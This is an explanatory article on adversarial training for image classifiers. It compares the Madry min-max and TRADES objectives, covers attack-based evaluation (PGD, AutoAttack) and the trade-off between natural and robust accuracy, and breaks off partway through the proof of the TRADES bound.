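# The Madry and TRADES adversarial training objectives and the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy

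## What do natural accuracy and robust accuracy measure?

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network, to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input by a small amount. During training, a search procedure looks for the small change to each image that most misleads the network, and the network learns to withstand it. Two versions have become standard. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) posed training as a min-max problem, which means choosing the network's weights to keep its loss small even on the worst allowed version of each image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss when the network's outputs change in response to a slight change in the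 image. Networks trained in either way resist attack far better than ordinary ones, but they tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images and still misclassify a large share of attacked ones.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong although it differs only slightly from one that the classifier gets right. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the human eye cannot tell the two versions apart. The effect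 is easy to reproduce. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) uses a lightly edited demonstration script to make squeezenet, an 18-layer network, classify a golden retriever as a cabbage butterfly.

Both networks were trained on ImageNet, over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Research on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10 more often, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes such as deer and truck, because training on it takes much less computation.

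Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change can matter by considering a unit in a network that multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude *m*, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε*mn*. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so with an average magnitude of 0.1, a change of 0.03 per number shifts the total by about 9. Random noise of the same size has no effect on the total on average, because its contributions cancel. Robustness research measures the worst case because the harm depends on the direction of the change.

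### Norms and budgets

With enough freedom an attacker could turn any image into any other, so a claim about robustness needs a limit. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. A norm turns that list into a single size, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

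The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length. For δ = (0.03, −0.04), these are 0.04 and 0.05. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε at once, while under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and the usual budget on ImageNet is 4/255 in ℓ∞. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equivalent, since changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that such budgets are chosen on the principle that the true label should stay the same everywhere within them. Otherwise, a classifier could be marked wrong for labelling the altered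 image correctly. As an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

The size of a change in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm is only a rough measure of whether an image still looks the same to a person. A slight rotation changes many pixel values by a lot, but people still see the same object. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

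### Two accuracies, two gaps

Let *f*(*x*) be the class that the model assigns to image *x*, and *y* the correct class. Then

$$\text{natural accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

On a test set, both accuracies are shares of images. A model's robust accuracy can never exceed its natural accuracy, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes, so an image that the model gets wrong unchanged also counts as a robust failure. Zhang and colleagues state the same fact in terms of errors (robust error is at least as large as natural error) and note that the two are equal when ε is zero. One model's robust accuracy can still be higher than another model's natural accuracy.

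People who write about the trade-off use "the gap" to mean two different things. The *accuracy drop* is the natural accuracy of a normally trained model minus that of an adversarially trained one. The *robustness gap* is a single model's natural accuracy minus its robust accuracy.

The original CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, now a historical baseline, show how much natural and robust accuracy can differ. Their network, a standard residual network made ten times wider, reached 95.2% natural accuracy with normal training. With adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, it reached 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adversarial training therefore lowered natural accuracy by 7.9 points and left a robustness gap of 41.5 points between natural accuracy and accuracy under attack.

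Bunzel (2026) observes in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust models usually report the new model's natural and robust accuracy but omit what the same architecture achieves with normal training. Bunzel supplied comparison figures for 186 published models. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget whose exact architecture had a known baseline, natural accuracy was on average 7.92 points below that baseline, so the 2017 result was quite ordinary. The individual gaps ranged from 2.18 to 15.76 points. They are rough because the baselines come from published papers and code repositories that used different training recipes. The gap also depends on the choice of baseline. Measured against the best normally trained model of any architecture, the average gap over all 98 models in that category is 12.01 points.

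### How an attack estimates robust accuracy

Counting natural accuracy requires one pass over the test set. Robust accuracy requires somebody to attack, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues also use inside training. The attack works on the loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which to move its value so that the loss rises. PGD takes a small step that way and then, if it has overstepped the budget, returns to the allowed region:

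$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which the attack leaves alone, α is the step size, and Π is the projection onto the set of images within ε of the original. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection just clips each value to its permitted range. (Despite the name, the attack climbs. It performs descent on the negative of the loss.)

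Suppose an image has two pixels with values (100, 200) on the 0–255 scale, and let ε = 8 and α = 2, the settings Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The first pixel may then range from 92 to 108 and the second from 192 to 208. Suppose the attack has reached (107, 195), where the gradient is (0.4, −0.1). The step uses only the signs of the gradient, +1 and −1, and not its sizes, so it leads to (109, 193). The first value is now out of range, so the projection reduces it to 108, giving (108, 193). The next step computes a new gradient at this point. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack would instead follow the gradient's own direction, and the projection would shorten the total change to length ε whenever it exceeded ε.

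If PGD finds a misclassified image within the budget, the network is not robust on that image, but PGD can also miss such images. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can give one that is much too high. On the same adversarially trained network, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy with a single large step, 50.0% with seven PGD steps and 45.8% with twenty. When they created the attack images on a separate, normally trained copy of the network and transferred them, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below natural accuracy.

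Computing exact robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. Certification methods can prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. The drop in natural accuracy is therefore more reliable than the robustness gap, because measuring it requires no attack. The robustness gap of 41.5 points is a minimum, since a better attack could only widen it.

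### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a worse problem than too few steps. The model's gradients stop giving PGD the information it needs, but the model is no harder to fool. This can happen by accident. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes and scores of 3 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.88. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change which class scores highest on any image, so the classifier's decisions and its true robust accuracy stay the same. But the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then becomes zero too, and PGD stays where it is.

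Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this defect. Its natural accuracy was 81.30%, and its accuracy under an improved form of PGD on the cross-entropy loss was 79.67%, which suggested that it was almost perfectly robust. Other attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant alone made plain PGD far more effective.

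In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not depend on masking. Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, or an attacker who sees only the model's outputs doing better than one who can read its weights. Many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that a model's robustness did not come from masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that some cases of masking show none of them.

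### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's remedy was a fixed battery of four attacks, AutoAttack, that leaves nothing for the tester to tune. Two of the four are forms of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. The first uses the cross-entropy loss. The second uses a loss designed to defeat the rescaling problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

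where *z* are the raw scores, *z*₍₁₎ is the highest of them and *z*₍₃₎ the third highest. Multiply every score by 100 and the factor cancels. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at particular wrong classes.) The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all and proceeds by random search. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it.

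Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a battery of attacks, on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Measured robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. The Madry model did comparatively well, with 87.14% natural accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a robustness gap of 43.1 points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. It fixes the datasets and budgets, and its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. It excludes models with zero gradients, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because these tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust. Its figures are still upper estimates. One model whose paper reported 52.4% scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues lowered this to 7.40% by restarting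 Square Attack 30 times. The leaderboard now flags any entry where Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, and it lists a lower figure whenever someone finds a stronger attack.

Both gaps remain under better testing. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison, natural accuracy averages 87.49% and AutoAttack accuracy 53.44%, a robustness gap of 34 points. Yet the definitions would allow a classifier to reach 95% on both. An explanation must cover both why learning to withstand small changes lowers a network's accuracy on unchanged images and why the network still misclassifies so many changed ones.

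## What does the Madry min-max objective ask a network to do?

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training images small. Mądry and colleagues kept the average but replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

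The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over images *x* and their correct labels *y*. The loss *L* is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on worst-case decisions around 1940.

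The formula nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches for the δ that most increases the loss, which is an attack on the network. The outer minimisation chooses weights to minimise the loss under that attack, which is tailored to each choice of weights.

If the inner maximum, which is the highest loss within the budget, is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct class has more than half of the probability on every allowed version of the image, so no allowed attack can succeed. A loss below 0.69 found by PGD does not guarantee this, because PGD only finds a value at or below the true maximum.

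### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale and used seven PGD steps of size 2.

1. The training program takes a batch of images and moves each one to a random point within its budget, changing every pixel value by some amount between −8 and 8.
2. It takes seven PGD steps from there, each uphill on the loss, with the weights frozen.
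3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the seventh point, using the original, correct label.
4. It moves the weights a little way against that gradient and discards the perturbed images.

Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a training iteration takes about eight times as much computation as in normal training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in starting PGD several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

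The attack used during training has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues also trained the wide network against Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full size ε. The resulting network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under that attack, compared with 90.3% of unchanged images, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%. A single step produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them, and a low training loss is then little evidence of robustness to other attacks.

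### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the perturbed image like any other training image. This is a shortcut, because the aim is to lower the worst-case loss, and the worst perturbation may change when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the shortcut is exact.

Write *g*(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over the allowed δ. Suppose the allowed set is closed and bounded, and the gradient of *g* with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. When the weights move in direction *h*, the worst-case loss then changes at the rate

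$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

where δ*(θ) is the set of all worst perturbations at θ. If this set has only one member, the gradient of φ is the gradient of *g* with that δ held fixed. For example, let *g* = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1 and θ = 0.5. The worst δ equals θ, so φ = θ²/2, which has slope 0.5. Holding δ at 0.5 and differentiating *g* with respect to θ also gives 0.5. Ignoring the movement of δ does no harm because the loss is flat in δ at its peak.

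Neural networks don't meet these conditions. They commonly use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, so the gradient jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues reply that the jumps make up a vanishingly small part of the space and that training will in practice never land on one. PGD also returns a local maximum instead of a global one. They reply that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the theorem covers an attacker confined to that region. This guarantee is weaker because the update makes progress against the perturbation that PGD found but may make none against a worse one that it missed. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can be misleading when the inner solution is far from optimal. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019)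 also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that training works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

When several perturbations tie for worst, following the gradient at one of them may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that any nonzero gradient among them gives a direction that does, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this corollary is false. Suppose a model has two weights and an image has two equally bad perturbations, whose gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of size η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by 3η, so the worst-case loss goes up. The original proof established that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall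 in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for smooth functions, but a maximum over several functions can have a kink from which it rises in both directions.

Near-ties for the worst perturbation seem to be common. In the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher compares perturbations of the same image found from different starting points and finds that they stay well apart but have similar losses. If a single perturbation is the worst, even narrowly, the shortcut is still correct for a small enough step, but a step of realistic size may go past the point where another perturbation becomes the worst.

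Latorre and colleagues proposed computing several perturbations and combining their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as a search for the best weighted combination. In the example above, equal weights give (1, 0), and a step against that direction lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with their method for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a rescaling of a network's internal signals). Plain PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they write that current theory cannot explain this. The missing guarantee has therefore not been much of a practical obstacle. In the original experiments, too, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both datasets.

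### How well PGD solves the inner problem

The loss has many local maxima as the pixel values vary, and PGD could easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, for both normally and adversarially trained networks, but were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

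The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. An image therefore has many different worst perturbations, all about equally bad. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find one with much higher loss, which would make a network trained against PGD robust to all such attacks.

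The experiment covers ten images, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it can't exclude isolated maxima with much higher loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so its allowed region has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and 100,000 starting points explore almost none of it. Accuracy can also vary with the number of starts even when the losses are tightly clustered, because an image counts as misclassified if any run crosses the decision boundary. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty. The CIFAR-10 result has held up better, since the Madry model's accuracy under AutoAttack is less than two points below the accuracy under twenty-step PGD reported in the original paper.

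MNIST also provided a case where PGD failed badly. Mądry and colleagues attacked their ℓ∞-trained network under an ℓ2 budget, and PGD found hardly any adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, a change large enough to alter which digit a person sees. In an early version of the paper, they interpreted this as real resistance. In the final version, they report that a gradient-free attack showed the network to be far more fragile. PGD probably failed because the network's first layer had learned to output zero for every pixel below a threshold, which leaves PGD without a gradient to follow at those pixels.

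Cevher points out that even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy could miss an adversarial example, because the perturbation with the highest loss may not cause a misclassification. For example, one perturbation might give the correct class a probability of 0.20 and each of nine wrong classes about 0.089. The network still classifies the input correctly, with a loss of 1.61. If another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, the network misclassifies the input, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) argue from this mismatch that the attacker and the network should optimise different quantities.

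### The linear case

With a linear classifier none of this uncertainty about the attack remains, because the inner problem has an exact solution. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of *w*·*x*, the weighted sum of the inputs. The margin *y*(*w*·*x*) is positive when the prediction is right. As in the single unit that Goodfellow and colleagues considered, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget does most harm by moving every input by the full ε, in a direction set by the sign of its weight. The lowest margin within the budget is therefore

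$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1, \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|$$

The attacker's gain depends only on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so it is the same for every image. Many tiny weights reduce robustness as much as a few large ones with the same ℓ1 norm.

In a simple example, an input has one strong feature that equals *y* on average and 100 weak features that each equal 0.1*y* on average, all with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The classifier with the best natural accuracy puts weight 1 on the strong feature and 0.1 on each weak one. Its average margin is 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2, half of which comes from the weak features, and the noise in the margin has standard deviation √2. But the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11, so an attacker who can change each feature by up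 to ε = 0.2 can lower every margin by 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, which is more than the average margin.

| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 features | 92.1% | 44.4% |
| Strong feature only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

At this budget, the Madry objective leads to the second classifier, which uses only the strong feature. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.2, and it also adds noise. Natural accuracy falls by 8 points because the objective excludes features that are informative but weaker than the attack. At ε = 0.05, the objective no longer excludes them. The classifier that uses all features then has a robust accuracy of 84.7%, against 82.9% for the strong feature alone, and its natural accuracy is also higher.

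*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves a similar threshold for a simplified linear loss with a cap on the size of each weight. If every feature's average is at least ε in magnitude, natural and adversarial training give the same weights with high probability. In real data, features can be very weak. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish the digits 3 and 7 on MNIST, and its error rate was 1.6% on unchanged images and 99% under attack at ε = 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1).

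The term ε‖*w*‖₁ resembles ℓ1 regularisation, a standard technique that adds a multiple of ‖*w*‖₁ to the training loss to keep weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in adversarial training the term is instead inside the loss, where it reduces the margin, so its influence fades once the margins are large enough. If a model is too simple to reach such margins, the influence persists and adversarial training makes the model's poor fit worse.

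For linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) found that adversarial training can be equivalent to familiar ways of shrinking the weights, with ε setting how strongly they shrink. When the model has more parameters than data points and ε is below a threshold, the trained model still fits the training data exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so.

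The outer problem is easier here as well. The worst-case loss of a linear classifier is convex in the weights, so it has no poor local minima. For such losses, a version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) shows that the gradient at any worst perturbation is a valid subgradient, which convex optimisation uses in place of a gradient at kinks. How training alternates with the attack still matters. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features. It proves that if each side responds optimally to the other's last move, the process may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. Practical training changes the weights only slightly after each attack,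 so the result is a reason for caution but does not closely describe what happens in practice.

### Why the network has to be large

To classify unperturbed images, a network only needs a decision boundary that separates points. The Madry objective also requires the boundary to stay outside a small box around each point, which may make its shape much more complicated. Madry and colleagues therefore expected robust classification to need larger networks.

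On MNIST, Madry et al. began with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size up to sixteen times the original. Even small networks classified images accurately after normal training, but after PGD training they predicted the same class for every image.

The collapse makes sense given the objective. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. If an accurate but fragile network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 under attack, its worst-case loss is 4.6. The Madry objective minimizes worst-case loss, so the network that ignores its input scores better, and a network too small to be both accurate and robust does best by giving up accuracy.

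On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with one ten times wider. The attacks in the table have a perturbation budget of 8/255, and PGD takes 20 steps.

| Network | Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Normal | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider | Normal | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
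| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The accuracy drop on unchanged images shrinks from 13.3 points in the standard network to 7.9 in the wide one. The extra width helps much less against PGD attacks, adding only 2.1 points of accuracy.

The training losses make this more puzzling. Mądry and colleagues report an average loss on attacked training images of 1.11 for the standard network and 0.0218 for the wide one. A loss of 0.0218 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class. The wide network had almost solved the min-max problem on its training images, at least against the PGD attack used in training, yet it still failed on more than half of the attacked test images. Lack of capacity can explain why the standard network had trouble fitting attacked images, but not why the wide network's success on the training set carried over so poorly to new images.

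### No dial except ε

The Madry objective has no separate term for the loss on unchanged images. It still limits this natural loss, because δ = 0 is among the allowed changes, so an image's natural loss can never exceed its worst-case loss. But it doesn't reward reducing the natural loss below that limit. Suppose two networks both have a worst-case loss of 1.2 on some image, and their losses on the unchanged version are 0.1 and 1.1. The objective scores them equally, although the first gives the right answer a probability of about 90% and the second only about 33%.

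An older objective did include the loss on unchanged images. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised α times this loss plus 1 − α times the loss after a one-step attack, with α = 0.5 throughout. On MNIST this improved natural accuracy, reducing one network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The attack was weak, so this doesn't show that a network can become strongly robust without losing natural accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' pure worst-case training lowered natural accuracy on MNIST from 99.2% to 98.8%, a much smaller drop than on CIFAR-10. How far the objective lowers natural accuracy depends heavily on the data.

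The only setting in the objective that controls this loss of natural accuracy is ε. At ε = 0 the objective reduces to normal training, and a larger ε excludes more features that are useful but weak. But ε also specifies the attack that the network should withstand, so the trade-off can't be adjusted without changing the attack used in training. In the linear example, a weight of 0.02 on each weak feature gives 88.0% natural accuracy and 72.2% robust accuracy at ε = 0.2. That is 3.9 points more natural accuracy and 6.6 points less robust accuracy than using the strong feature alone, and someone who expects few attacks might well prefer it. Training at ε = 0.2 will never produce this classifier, and training at ε ≈ 0.08 would do so only by preparing the model for a weaker attack than the one it will face.

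## How does TRADES separate accuracy from robustness?

TRADES has the setting that the Madry objective lacks. Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary loss on unchanged images and added a penalty for any change in the network's output that an attacker can cause within the budget. Most later work writes the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

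Here *f*_θ(*x*) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image *x*, and *L* is cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities *q* is from another list *p*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The TRADES penalty is zero only when the model assigns identical class probabilities to the clean and perturbed inputs. Its weight is β (1/λ in the original paper), and the correct label *y* appears only in the ordinary loss. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), TRADES trains a classifier to give invariant output, whereas the Madry objective trains it to have a small loss under attack.

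Zhang and colleagues arrived at this form through a theorem about binary classifiers. The theorem explains why the objective has two terms, but the objective people train with departs from the theorem in several ways.

### Natural error plus boundary error

With two classes, let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let *f*(*x*) be a single score whose sign is the prediction. The prediction is right when *f*(*x*)*y* is positive. The natural error is the share of images *x* with *f*(*x*)*y* ≤ 0, and the robust error is the share for which some *x*′ within the budget has *f*(*x*′)*y* ≤ 0.

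An image can count towards the robust error for two reasons. The classifier may get it wrong unchanged, or it may get it right unchanged but wrong at some *x*′ within the budget. In the latter case the score changes sign between *x* and *x*′, so the image lies within ε of the decision boundary. No image fits both descriptions, so the two shares add up:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

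The last term is the boundary error, the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. It equals the robustness gap, so it was at least 41.5% for the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

The equation holds for every classifier on every dataset, so it can't show that a trade-off exists. It only separates two kinds of failure. Whether reducing one increases the other depends on the data.

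### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where natural and robust error conflict. The input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1, the label is −1 from 0 to 0.1, +1 from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, follows the stripes exactly. A trivial alternative predicts +1 everywhere.

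| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier makes no mistakes on unchanged inputs, but an attacker who can move an input by up to ε can always push it into a neighbouring stripe, because each stripe is only ε wide. The constant classifier is wrong on half of the inputs but has no decision boundary for an attacker to cross, so its robust error is also 1/2, the lowest any classifier can achieve on this data.

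The example proves that the two goals can conflict, but it relies on an attacker who can change the true label. An input at 0.05 has the label −1, and a change of 0.1 moves it to 0.15, where the correct label is +1. The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are meant to be too small to change the true label. If gaps wider than 2ε separated the stripes, a classifier could place its boundaries in the middle of the gaps and have zero natural error and zero boundary error.

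Gaps matter because a classifier that gives each answer half of the time must split the data in half, and unless its boundary runs through a gap, many inputs will lie close to it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a family of single-peaked distributions with independent features, the share of inputs within ε of such a boundary grows at least in proportion to ε. This share is smallest for a flat boundary through normally distributed data. Even then, if each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, about 8% of inputs are close enough for the attacker to push across the boundary.

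### Losses that stand in for error counts

Both kinds of error are counts. A slight change to the weights usually changes no prediction, so the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot reduce it. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ(*f*(*x*)*y*), which falls as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. Examples include the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), and the logistic loss, φ(α) = log₂(1 + e^(−α)), which is the two-class version of cross-entropy.

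Minimising a surrogate only helps if the scores that minimise it also give the right predictions. Suppose that inputs like *x* have the label +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The average loss from giving them the score α is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

Let *H*(η) be the lowest value of this expected loss over all scores, and *H*⁻(η) the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the sign of the less likely label. The loss φ is classification-calibrated if *H*⁻(η) is greater than *H*(η) whenever η differs from 1/2. Predicting the less likely label then always gives an expected loss above the minimum. With the hinge loss and η = 0.8, the best score is 1, which gives an expected loss of 0.4. The best score that is zero or negative is 0, which gives an expected loss of 1, or 0.6 more.

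The ψ-transform gives this extra loss as a function of θ = 2η − 1, the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. If the extra loss is not convex in θ, ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, which matches the example, since η = 0.8 gives θ = 0.6. For the exponential loss e^(−α), ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that ψ connects a classifier's surrogate loss with its error count. Let *R*_φ be the average surrogate loss, and let a star mark the lowest value that any classifier can reach. Then

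$$R_{\text{nat}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big)$$

If a classifier's average loss is 0.02 above the minimum, its natural error is at most 2 percentage points above the minimum for the hinge loss, 17 points for the logistic loss, and 20 points for the exponential loss.

### The upper bound

Zhang and colleagues used this inequality to bound the robust error. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for any classification-calibrated φ that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero, and for any λ > 0,

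$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

The proof takes five steps.

1. Subtract the Bayes classifier's natural error from both sides of the decomposition. The left side becomes the one in the theorem, and the right side becomes *R*_nat(*f*) − *R*\*_nat plus the boundary error.
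2. Replace the excess natural error with its limit from the ψ inequality.
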